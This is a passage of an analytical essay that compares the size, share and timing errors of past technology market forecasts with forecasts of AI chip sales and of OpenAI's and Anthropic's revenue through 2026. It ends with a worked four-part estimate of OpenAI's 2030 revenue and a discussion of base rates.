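| Satellite television, Bass 1992 for 1999 | 7 | +0.06 | Under 1 early | – |
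| Online retail, Forrester 1999 for 2004 | 5 | −0.95 | 6.6 late | – |
| Online business trade, BCG 1999 for 2003 | 4 | −0.56 | 3.3 late | – |
| Digital video recorders, Forrester 2000 for 2005 | 5 | −1.41 or worse | More than 2 late | – |
| Online advertising, JPMorgan 2002 for 2006 | 4 | +0.60 | Early | – |
| Cloud, IDC 2008 for 2012 | 4 | −0.05 | 0.2 late | – |
| Cloud, Gartner 2009 for 2013 | 4 | −0.14 | 0.8 late | 3 |
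| Smartphones, Gartner 2011 for 2015 | 4 | +0.25 | 1.5 early | 33 |
| Smartphones, IDC 2011 for 2015 | 4 | +0.38 | 2.1 early | 37 |
| Public cloud, Forrester 2011 for 2020 | 9 | +0.68 | 2.6 early | 45 |
| PC operating systems, Gartner 1991 for 1995 | 4 | – | – | 39 |

The median log error of size, ignoring signs, is 0.60, so the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.8. The median timing error is a little over two years, on forecasts that mostly looked four or five years ahead. Five of the 14 forecasts with a timing figure (36 percent) pass the test that Fye and colleagues used, close to the 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts that passed it at horizons of up to ten years.

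### Ranking the errors

The ranking of the three errors depends on whether share error is measured in percentage points or in logs, and weighting the log errors by actual sales changes it again. When share error is in points, the comparable size error is the gap between the forecast and the actual market, as a percentage of the actual market. The table gives medians, and its log figures for share leave out IDC's smartphone forecast, which covers the same phones as Gartner's.

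| Measure | Size | Share | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log error, every layer or firm equal | 0.60 | 1.26 | Share |
| Log error, weighted by actual sales | 0.60 | 0.58 | About equal |
| Percent of the actual market | 49 | 37 | Size |

Comparing size and share errors within the same forecast is fairer, because the median size errors come mostly from forecasts that gave no shares. In the four forecasts that allow this, the share error was larger in percentage terms in both smartphone forecasts, and the size error was larger in both cloud forecasts. Using weighted logs, the share error was also larger in Forrester's cloud forecast (1.10 against 0.68). So the ranking depends on the measure, although the share error ranks highest on the one people usually have in mind when they say forecasters cannot pick winners.

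Share errors look large largely because of firms with very few sales, such as BlackBerry in Gartner's smartphone forecast. Weighting by actual sales cuts the median share error by more than half. Some large errors on small forecast shares remain after weighting. Forrester gave public cloud infrastructure 3 percent of the market and it got 20 percent, an error that still counts heavily because infrastructure became a big business.

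The table cannot rank size error against timing error, because both columns measure the same miss, but it can show how each compares with share error. If the whole miss is due to size, the median size error is 0.60 and the timing error is zero. If it is all due to timing, these values are reversed. If the miss is split evenly, each error is 0.30, about half the weighted share error. This reasoning fails when a market develops late but ends up bigger than expected, because the two errors then partly cancel and each can be larger than the total miss.

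Later counts help somewhat in telling the errors apart. Online retail and online business trade both eventually reached the levels forecasters had named, so delay is the natural explanation for those misses. Mobile phones far exceeded the assumed ceiling, so those forecasts were wrong about size as well as speed.

The table is also a small collection of forecasts that people happened to remember, and mobile phones are the most famous of them. Without the five mobile phone forecasts, the median size error drops from 0.60 to 0.47 in logs, below the weighted share error, and from 49 to 39 percent of the actual market, almost equal to the share error. Because there are only five share forecasts, one choice about the market boundary in Forrester's 2011 cloud forecast can also change the answer. If virtual private clouds are included, that forecast's size error falls to 0.33 and its share error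 to 9 points, though this comparison combines every layer except infrastructure and so hides any errors among the others. The median share error would then be 33 points, and the median weighted log error would drop to about 0.35.

### Evidence from company earnings

Stock analysts have left a much larger record, because they forecast the profits of thousands of companies every year. In *Professional Expectations*, Elton, Gruber and Gultekin (1984) studied consensus forecasts, which average several analysts' estimates, for many firms. They asked how large the errors were, where they came from, and whether some firms were harder to forecast than others.

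Harris (1999), in *The Accuracy, Bias and Efficiency of Analysts' Long Run Earnings Growth Forecasts*, measured where the errors came from at a horizon closer to that of most market forecasts. The data are forecasts of US companies' earnings growth over five years, made each April from 1982 to 1992. Harris split the mean squared error into three parts:

total = error for the whole economy + error for each industry relative to the economy + error for each company relative to its industry

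The last column of the table takes the square root of each part, which puts it back into percentage points of growth a year.

| Part | Percent of squared error | Typical error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 9 | 8 |
| Industry | 36 | 16 |
| Company | 55 | 20 |

The industry part of the error roughly corresponds to an error about market size, and the company part to an error about market share. The match is loose because earnings also depend on profit margins. Company errors were the largest, but only by a quarter when measured in points of growth rather than squared error. Their share of the squared error rose from 36 percent for forecasts made in 1982 to 68 percent for those made in 1992, while the economy's share fell from 18 percent to almost nothing.

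Analysts were poor at ranking companies too. When they forecast that one company would grow ten percentage points a year faster than another, it grew only about two points faster on average. Forecasting zero growth for every company would have produced a slightly smaller squared error than the analysts' forecasts did. The fifth of companies with the highest forecast growth had almost five times the squared error of the fifth with the lowest, which suggests that forecasts for firms in new markets are especially prone to error.

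In *The Relative Importance of Determinants of the Quality of Financial Analysts' Forecasts*, Coën, Desfleurs and L'Her (2007) studied 380,807 forecasts, made no more than nine months ahead, for companies in 18 developed countries outside the US from 1990 to 2004. They estimated how much of the variation in errors was associated with a company's country, its industry, the number of analysts following it, and whether it made a loss or its earnings fell. Industry accounted for only about 1 percent, even in 2000 and 2001, when it briefly mattered more than country. The share that none of these factors explained grew from 67 percent in 1990 to 82 percent in 2004, measured on the size of the errors regardless of direction.

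Both studies find that errors about individual companies are larger than errors about industries, but their estimates of the industry share differ widely, at 36 percent and 1 percent. Some of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Even if the errors of companies in the same industry were unrelated, the average error of a three-company industry would still contain a third of the squared error, because three random errors rarely cancel exactly. Narrow industries would therefore make Harris's industry share too large. Coën and colleagues mostly avoided this by using eleven broad industries, but they attributed losses and falling earnings to individual companies. When a whole industry slumps, many of its companies lose money at once, so their method probably makes the industry share too small.

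The overall error shrinks as the date being forecast approaches. Chopra (1998), in *Why so Much Error in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts?*, found that forecasts of total earnings were 11.2 percent too high at the start of a year and analysts kept cutting them as the year went on. Forecasts further ahead are much worse. De Bondt (1992), in *Earnings Forecasts and Share Price Reversals*, writes that medium- and long-term forecasts "almost amount to pure error."

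These forecasts cover established companies with published accounts. Forecasters have less information about firms in a market that barely exists, so the errors there are probably larger for both companies and industries.

### Picking start-ups

Venture capitalists forecast the success of young companies with almost no track record. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that it can be "virtually impossible" to know whether a product or business model will succeed before investing in it.

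Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, tested this with the records of a Chicago venture capital firm that considered more than 8,000 start-ups between 2015 and 2021. The firm studied 361 of them closely and scored each on its team, market, product and prospects for further funding or a sale. Jang and Kaplan then checked how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024. The table gives the correlation between each score and whether the company had raised more than a given amount, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

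| Score | Over $10 million | Over $25 million | Over $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Market | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Funding and sale prospects | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

A correlation of 0.15 means the score accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in outcomes. With 361 companies, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.05 in either direction, so most of the figures in the last two columns are indistinguishable from zero. But only about nine companies raised more than $50 million, which is too few to show much about any score.

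The firm chose companies better than its scores suggest. Of the companies it invested in, 32 percent raised more than $10 million, compared with 15 percent of those it scored and rejected and 10 percent of those it never scored. Part of this gap could exist because the firm helped its companies find later investors. The correlations also cover only companies that had passed a first screening, and leaving out the obviously weak candidates lowers correlations.

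Other studies disagree about how much skill there is in predicting which ventures will succeed. Jang and Kaplan cite Kerr and colleagues, who found that another successful venture firm's scores were unrelated to how its investments turned out. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky found that a group of experts could collectively predict which ventures were commercially viable, and that the experts did not need to know the industry or the science.

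Investors' successes may owe more to markets than to individual companies. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that each additional company that went public among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of such successes up to 8 percent higher afterwards. Much of the success came from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms that had done this once could not reliably do it again. The size and timing of a market can therefore matter a great deal even to an investor who thinks the job is to pick companies.

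### How horizon, growth and concentration change the ranking

Forrester made three forecasts of the 2020 public cloud market, and their errors changed as 2020 approached. The table compares the forecasts with Gartner's revised count in three groups: applications, infrastructure with platforms, and everything else. The log error of share is weighted by actual sales.

| Forecast made | Horizon (years) | Size, log error | Share, log error | Size, percent of actual market | Share, points |
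|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 49 | 45 |
| 2014 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 39 | 31 |
| 2016 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 25 | 27 |

Between 2014 and 2016 Forrester cut its size error by more than a third but its share error by only about an eighth, so the share error became the larger of the two in percentage terms. IDC put applications at 48 percent of the market in 2020, while Gartner put them at 38 percent. Using IDC's figure would reduce the 2016 share error to about 18 points and make the size error the larger one again.

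Growth matters at least as much as horizon. Gartner's weighted share error for smartphones was 0.49. By the g × d rule, this delay would do the same damage to a forecast:

delay = 0.49 ÷ g

On the logistic curve with a speed of 0.55, that delay is 11 months when the market is tiny, nearly two years at the midpoint, and about nine years when the market is at 90% of its ceiling. In forecasts of very young markets, the date therefore matters at least as much as the winner.

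Share errors depend on how concentrated the market becomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a firm a share f and the firm ends up with the whole market. The forecaster has misallocated 100 × (1 − f) points, and the weighted log error is −ln f. A forecast of three equal firms would be off by 67 points and 1.10 in logs, the same log error as getting the market's size wrong by a factor of three. If the market instead settled into three equal firms, that forecast would have no share error. Gartner's 2009 cloud forecast had an error of 3 points, but it divided the market only into advertising and everything else, and neither part drove out the other.

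In 2016, smartphone sales were growing by only 5 percent a year, and most phones ran Android. At that growth rate, a market would have to be ten years late to cause as large a forecast error as Gartner's mistakes about operating systems did.

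## How forecasts of the AI industry have done since 2022

Most forecasts of the AI industry are for years that have not ended yet. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Nobody can check that forecast before 2031. Analysts have since raised many of their other forecasts, which shows only that their opinions have changed. It doesn't prove the old forecasts wrong, though people often take it that way, because the new ones could turn out to be less accurate.

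*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews forecasts from 2023 and 2024, mostly by unnamed firms other than Creative Strategies, the research firm where Ben Bajarin works. It separates outcomes from revised forecasts and includes several forecasts for years that have ended. As the title suggests, most of the forecasts were too low, so the review, like Kelly's table of mobile subscribers, gives little evidence of how often forecasters err in each direction.

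### Chips

The table gives the forecasts of chip sales that can be scored, in billions of dollars. The actual figure for memory in 2025 is Creative Strategies' own estimate.

| Forecast | Year | Forecast | Actual | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, made in late 2023 | 2024 | 130 | 165 | +0.24 |
| Memory chips, made in 2024 | 2025 | 206 | 230–240 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| All chips, made in January 2024 | 2024 | 645 | 630.5 | −0.02 |
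| All chips, made in January 2024 | 2025 | 718 | 795.6 | +0.10 |

The forecast of all chip sales was 2.3 percent too high for 2024, and sales in 2025 were 10.8 percent above the forecast. These errors are small compared with the median error of 0.60 for the older markets, but the forecasters were forecasting an established industry only a year or two ahead.

Memory sales were harder to forecast because memory prices swing. Bajarin thinks forecasters treated the rise in sales as an ordinary recovery that would level off. But AI servers needed more memory than other servers, and the fast memory that sits beside AI chips took up factory space that would otherwise have been used for ordinary memory.

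The forecast for 2024 was close to the actual total, probably because errors for memory and other chips offset each other. The forecast for all chips was $645 billion. If the same forecaster expected $130 billion for memory, that left $515 billion for other chips, which actually brought in $465.5 billion. Memory would then have been 27 percent above the forecast and other chips 10 percent below it, with the total only 2 percent off. This check is rough because the two forecasts may have come from different firms.

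Forecasts of AI chip sales were much further off. In June 2023 one forecaster put sales of AI computing chips at about $43 billion for that year and $125 billion for 2027. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia's data-center business alone took in $75.2 billion. At that pace, Nvidia would need about five months to take in what the forecaster expected the whole industry to sell in 2027.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Nvidia's figure includes complete systems and networking equipment. A bound helps here. The forecast path grows by about 31 percent a year, which puts 2026 at $96 billion. Four quarters like Nvidia's would come to $301 billion, so the path could be right for 2026 only if chips made up less than a third of that and no other company sold any. If half of Nvidia's revenue came from chips, the log error would be at least

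ln(150/96) = +0.45

and the market would have passed the level forecast for 2027 at least a year early.

Part of the explanation is how forecasters estimated demand. In March 2023, one forecaster assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 large AI models over the next one to two years, adding $10 billion to $15 billion to sales of graphics processors, the most common AI chips. That is about $250 million of chips per model. The estimate left out inference, running a finished model to answer people's requests. Every request uses chips, so the market kept growing after companies had built the models. AT&T had made a similar mistake when it estimated demand for mobile phones from the customers who wanted one in 1979.

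Forecasters underestimated mobile phones partly because prices collapsed, but chip prices rose. Bajarin says that Creative Strategies modeled how many chips the factories would make but did not expect sellers to be able to charge so much more for them.

Forecasters also misjudged how long shortages would last. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. In August 2023 a forecaster saw little chance that packaging would hold back production after 2024. In July 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, still said packaging supply was tight enough to limit its customers' growth, so the shortage has lasted at least a year and a half longer than the forecaster expected.

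The review's most striking comparisons are between old and new forecasts for 2027, which can't yet be checked against results. Creative Strategies now expects AI chip sales of $720 billion that year (or $770 billion in another passage), compared with $125 billion in the old forecast. It also expects seven companies to spend $1.18 trillion on capital projects, while a 2024 forecast put spending on data centers worldwide at $500 billion. A 2022 forecast that all chip sales would reach $1 trillion in 2030 is closer to being tested. Sales grew by 26 percent in 2025, and if they grow that fast again, they will just pass $1 trillion in 2026, four years early.

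### How many companies use AI

Spending on chips ran ahead of the forecasts, but companies adopted AI more slowly than their own managers expected. In an early survey, chief technology officers thought nearly every company would be using AI by the end of 2024. Bajarin compares this with later surveys of chief information officers, in which 30 percent had AI in production in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025.

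The share using AI depends on what counts as use. In another 2024 survey, 52 percent of respondents had at least one use of AI running, but only 10 percent had AI in production at scale. Both figures are far below nearly universal use.

This is a timing error if adoption eventually reaches the forecast level. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, going from 30 to 39 percent in a year implies a speed of 0.40, and companies would reach 90 percent in about 2032. Two surveys are not enough to establish a curve, so the only firm conclusion is that adoption was at least a year behind the forecast by the end of 2025. The managers' mistake resembles the one Forrester made in 1999, when it relied on companies' plans to trade online. Bajarin thinks people treated a company with one working use of AI as if it had already reorganized its work around AI.

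Estimates of company spending do not show whether the market was bigger or smaller than forecast. In 2023 a forecaster expected companies to spend about $150 billion on generative AI software within three years. Bajarin estimates $175 billion to $200 billion for 2026, about 25 percent more at the midpoint, but that includes services and the cost of running models. If those make up more than a fifth of the total, software spending is below the forecast. Estimates of the whole AI market in 2025 differed by a factor of 40, so a 25 percent gap between two figures that cover different kinds of spending means very little.

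Spending on AI can be high even when adoption is late if the companies that do use AI spend heavily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures that suggest they do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that the same customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same period. If the retention figure covers all its customers, roughly three-quarters of its revenue came from customers who were already paying the year before. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months.

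### What OpenAI and Anthropic planned

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue that goes to developers of AI models. Both told investors early in 2026 how fast they expected to grow. According to the research group Epoch AI, which collects the companies' own disclosures and press reports, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times for the year and Anthropic projected 4 times or less. The table applies these multiples to the run rates at the end of 2025, in billions of dollars.

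| Company | Run rate, end of 2025 | Planned growth | Implied run rate, end of 2026 | Latest run rate | Log error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 2.2 times | 44 | Nearly 50 (September 30) | +0.13 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 4 times or less | 36 or less | 81 (October 31) | +0.81 or more |

Both companies exceeded their plans before the end of the year, OpenAI slightly and Anthropic by more than a factor of two. The multiples may have referred to revenue for the whole year, but Anthropic's projection would still have been too low. Its 2025 revenue was under $5 billion, so four times that is less than $20 billion, and it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

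The $81 billion run rate comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the company scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. If Anthropic's sales stayed at the October level until the end of December, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion, a third less than the run rate.

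Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. In 2026, quarterly revenue more than doubled from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, then grew by about half to $17.0 billion in the third.

OpenAI seems to have had a harder year than the table suggests. Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* (2026) reports that the company missed several monthly targets early in the year after losing business customers and programmers to Anthropic. Either the monthly targets were higher than the budget or OpenAI caught up later.

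Both plans may have been cautious on purpose, which Kelly considered understandable for mobile operators. But a forecaster with no reason for caution could easily have aimed too low as well. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, add the two companies' run rates together. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Someone who assumed in January 2025 that the previous year's growth would continue would have forecast

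6.5 × (6.5 ÷ 2.1) ≈ $20 billion

for January 2026, a third too low. The same method a year later would have given about $79 billion for mid-August 2026, a quarter too low.

You and Bye suggest that the second acceleration came from coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, which became good enough around the end of 2025. ChatGPT's launch had produced a similar jump in 2023, and growth slowed afterwards. If they are right, the two companies' revenue follows a series of S-curves, as mobile phone adoption did when business users bought phones first and families later. Growth may already be slowing again. The companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again.

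### The $20 billion cut

On October 8, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that documents OpenAI had shared with its backers put its annualized revenue close to $50 billion at the end of September, almost a third below the roughly $70 billion the press had been reporting. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* summarizes the report.

The Nasdaq index fell 1.25 percent that day, with Oracle down 5.5 percent and CoreWeave down 8 percent, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. OpenAI had counted the same sales in two ways, and nothing in the documents showed that it was selling less than before.

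The difference concerns AI sold through cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain sales of this kind, OpenAI records only its own share. Both methods follow American accounting rules. Investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI gave them one that used Anthropic's method, and the press reported that figure.

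Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, later called the higher figure a miscalculation. The accounting explanation is more convincing because two news organizations got it from people who knew about the figures, and because it explains why the wrong number was so specific. The cut was therefore a change of market boundary, much like Gartner's decision to stop counting advertising as cloud spending, and should not count as a forecast error.

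The two companies can still be compared roughly on the same basis. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October. If it grew steadily in between, it was about $75 billion at the end of September.

| Method | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | 50 | 75 | 50% |
| Anthropic's method for both | 68–70 | 75 | 8–11% |

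Most of Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting. Putting Anthropic on OpenAI's method requires knowing how much of its customers' payments the cloud companies keep. Its run rate would fall to $50 billion only if they kept a third of all customer payments, including those made directly to Anthropic. OpenAI's partners kept 26 to 29 percent by the same measure, so Anthropic was probably ahead on either method, though not by much.

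Anthropic's finances will be easier for outsiders to check because it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and now has to publish regular accounts. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Leaks about its revenue had already been accurate. The press reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and the filing showed $16.96 billion. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so most of what people know about its revenue still comes from investor documents and unnamed sources.

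### A trend line that called the change of leader

At the start of 2026 OpenAI's run rate was more than twice Anthropic's. Epoch AI had fitted a simple exponential curve to each company's run rate from when it first reached $1 billion, and found that OpenAI's was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. It then worked out where the curves would cross.

The arithmetic is short. If a company with a run rate of $9 billion is chasing one with $20 billion, the time it needs is the log of the ratio between them divided by the difference between their log growth rates:

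ln(20/9) ÷ (ln 10 − ln 3.4) = 0.80 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.74 years

Extrapolating from only the last pair of data points would put the crossover in late September 2026. Epoch AI used all the data points and got August 2026, with both companies at about $43 billion. Its 90 percent interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because growth that fast usually slows. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would move the crossover to December. Under the companies' own plans, Anthropic would grow more slowly and the crossover would come in about May 2027. When the forecast appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, one reader replied that Anthropic would be lucky to catch up by the end of the year.

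The crossover came sooner than any of these dates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's run rate had more than tripled from $9 billion and the two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion, so they were roughly equal. You and Bye warn that the dates and figures behind such estimates are uncertain. On the companies' own figures, Anthropic drew level about four months before the trend line's central date, but within its interval. If OpenAI's partners took the same proportion of its sales all year, the crossover came around June on Anthropic's accounting method.

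The simple trend line therefore beat both the more cautious curve and the companies' plans. It was less accurate about the level, because the run rates crossed at about $28 billion and not $43 billion. Since then it has been very close for one company and too low for the other:

| Company and date | Trend line ($ billion) | Reported ($ billion) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 43 | Over 40 | −0.07 |
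| OpenAI, end of September | 50 | Nearly 50 | 0.00 |
| Anthropic, August | 43 | 65 | +0.41 |
| Anthropic, end of October | 70 | 81 | +0.15 |

This is one successful forecast over less than a year, and its wide interval of 14 months made it easier to be right. The trend line may also soon stop fitting OpenAI's revenue. On December 4, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, covered a report that OpenAI's growth had stalled after it launched a new model in November. If that meant revenue did not grow after September, OpenAI would end the year about a quarter below the trend line's $68 billion.

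### Which error has been largest so far

The forecasts for the two companies can be split into size and share, like the forecasts of smartphones, with the companies' combined run rate as the market. If their plans meant steady growth through the year, and Anthropic's meant the full 4 times, they imply run rates of $32.7 billion for OpenAI and $21.4 billion for Anthropic by mid-August. The last column is the log error of share, weighted by actual revenue.

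| Forecast for mid-August 2026 | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Log error of size | Anthropic's share | Share error (points) | Log error of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' plans | 54 | +0.66 | 40% | 22 | 0.45 |
| Epoch AI's trend lines | 86 | +0.20 | 50% | 12 | 0.24 |
| Reported | 105 | – | 62% | – | – |

For Anthropic, the plan's errors of size and share added up:

ln(105/54.1) + ln(61.9/39.6) = ln(65/21.4)

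0.66 + 0.45 = 1.11

For OpenAI, the errors in market size and share mostly cancelled (0.66 − 0.46 = 0.20). The company did better than it had budgeted because the market grew so much, even though it lost share. The accounting difference hardly affects this result. Counting both companies' cloud sales in Anthropic's way lowers its share in both the plans and the outcome, and the share error is still 22 points.

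Size was the larger error in the plans by every measure. They put the combined run rate 48 percent below the outcome and misallocated 22 points of share. The trend lines had about equal errors of size and share. Size was also the larger error in forecasts for AI chips, so market size has been the worst-forecast component so far, and forecasters have mostly guessed too low.

The plans were off by only four and a half months. They implied a combined run rate of $54 billion in mid-August, and the two companies reached $55 billion at the end of March. The clear exception to the low forecasts is company adoption, which came later than managers expected.

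Market shares were also easy to forecast by early 2026, because the two leading companies were already clear and a forecaster only had to estimate how they would divide the revenue. You and Bye put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million. A forecaster working that year would have had to pick both companies from among many laboratories and software companies, and would almost certainly have made larger errors about individual firms.

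The forecasts also don't cover profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue rose by almost half. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program and $5.0 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. About 30 percent of the quarter's revenue went to the owners of the data centers for this short-notice computing alone.

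## What the record implies for forecasting AI's economic path

OpenAI's forecast of more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030 combines at least four guesses: how large the market will be, when it will reach that size, how much of the money will go to companies that develop AI models, and how much of that OpenAI will get. Earlier forecasters made errors of all four kinds, by amounts now roughly known. An analyst can therefore estimate a range for each guess separately, then combine the ranges.

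### A forecast in four parts

The calculation adds a term for timing to the earlier formula:

firm revenue = market size if on schedule × e^(−g × d) × layer share × firm share

As before, g is the market's log growth rate and d is how many years late it is.

The example here is for OpenAI. It is an illustration and not a prediction, and anyone who dislikes an input can replace it. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Growth of 50 percent a year would take it to about $1 trillion in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly half of the market in August, and OpenAI had about 40 percent of their combined revenue. The example treats the two companies as the whole layer, because every other company that mainly develops models had a run rate below $1 billion. If these shares hold, OpenAI's revenue in 2030 will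 be

$1,000 billion × 50% × 40% = $200 billion

Each input then gets an 80 percent range, which the forecaster expects to contain the true value eight times out of ten. The widths come from the errors in forecasts of older markets. The ranges for size and timing together imply a typical miss of 0.60 in logs, which was the median miss in those forecasts. The two share ranges together imply an average miss of 0.58, which was the median weighted share error. The forecaster has to judge how to divide that 0.58 between the layer and the firm, because few of the old forecasts gave both.

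| Component | Central guess | 80 percent range | Half-width in logs | Part of the spread | Revenue range if this were known exactly ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size if on schedule | $1,000 billion | $455–2,200 billion | 0.79 | 29% | 58–690 |
| Timing | On schedule | 2 years early to 2 years late | 0.81 | 30% | 59–680 |
| Model developers' share | 50% | 30–83% | 0.51 | 12% | 50–790 |
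| OpenAI's share of the layer | 40% | 18–88% | 0.79 | 29% | 58–690 |
| OpenAI's revenue | $200 billion | $46–870 billion | 1.47 | 100% | – |

Multiplying the four low ends gives $11 billion and multiplying the four high ends gives $3.6 trillion, but four independent guesses seldom all go wrong in the same direction. Independent errors combine through their squares:

√(0.79² + 0.81² + 0.51² + 0.79²) = 1.47

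The range therefore runs from about $46 billion to $870 billion, which is $200 billion divided and multiplied by e^1.47, or 4.35. Knowing any one component exactly would barely narrow it. OpenAI's own figure of $280 billion is well inside the range, and on these inputs the company has a 38 percent chance of exceeding it.

The top of the example's range is too high, because in about 11 percent of the outcomes the firm or the layer gets more than 100 percent of its market. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If better AI makes the market larger and brings it sooner, the errors of size and timing add up directly, and the range widens to between $31 billion and $1.3 trillion.

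The assumed growth rate matters most for the size of timing errors. A market that arrives a year late is a third smaller than expected if it grows 50 percent a year, and two-thirds smaller if it triples each year. With a range of two years either way, timing would account for 30 percent of the spread at the slower rate and 76 percent at the faster one.

An out-of-date starting figure can do as much harm as a wrong growth rate. In a survey that Epoch AI analyzed, 421 people forecast the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI developer xAI at the end of 2025. The median was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The miss splits almost evenly:

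ln(6.4/4.7) + ln(4.75/3.40) = ln(30.4/16)

0.31 + 0.33 = 0.64

The first term is the stale figure, and the second is growth of 4.75 times where the median forecast implied 3.40 times. Forecasters can be right about the technology and still be wrong about the money by a factor of two. The same people expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best model got 40.7 percent.

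### When a base rate should give way

Skeptics of these revenue forecasts often start from base rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws for both its AI models* reports that, by Epoch AI's count, only seven US companies in the past fifty years grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. At the time, OpenAI reportedly planned to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029.

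Michael Mauboussin, now at Morgan Stanley, made a broader comparison in February 2026, according to Deep News' *Oracle's Guidance Exceeds Expectations, But Historical Data Paints a Cautious Picture*. He used nearly 18,900 observations of US listed companies from 1950 to 2024 that started with revenue of $2 billion to $5 billion. Their revenue grew by an average of 7.0 percent a year over five years, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI had forecast growth from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108 percent a year. No company in the sample had grown that fast.

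If something has never happened in N independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its probability at no more than about 3/N:

3 ÷ 18,900 ≈ 0.016%

That gives odds of about 1 to 6,300. To reach even odds, a forecaster would need evidence about 6,300 times as likely if OpenAI's forecast is right as if it is wrong. The required ratio is probably lower, because many of the observations must be overlapping periods from the same companies and so are not independent.

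Growth since then has lowered the growth rate the forecast requires. OpenAI had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and needed to grow 83 percent a year from there to reach $145 billion in 2029. From its run rate of nearly $50 billion in September 2026, it needs to grow about 47 percent a year. Anthropic has grown even faster. Its revenue was under $5 billion in 2025 and will be about $53 billion in 2026 if sales stay at October's level. If its sales in 2027 average only 24 percent above October's level, its revenue will pass $100 billion about two years after it was below $10 billion.

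Forecasters should set aside a base rate when a company has already done something that the base rate made nearly impossible, because that company probably differs from those in the sample. But they should set it aside only for the question that the evidence addresses. Revenue in 2025 and 2026 is strong evidence that AI developers can grow much faster than other companies of their size. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because growth usually slows as companies get larger. The Decoder mentions the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, which both reached $10 billion in annual revenue quickly and have yet to pass $40 billion.

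The revenue figures don't change other base rates. Mauboussin also cites Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects, in which 47.9 percent finished within budget, 8.5 percent finished within budget and on time, and 0.5 percent did both and delivered the expected benefits. Fast sales of AI subscriptions give no reason to expect builders to finish data centers on schedule.

### How far AI resembles the earlier markets

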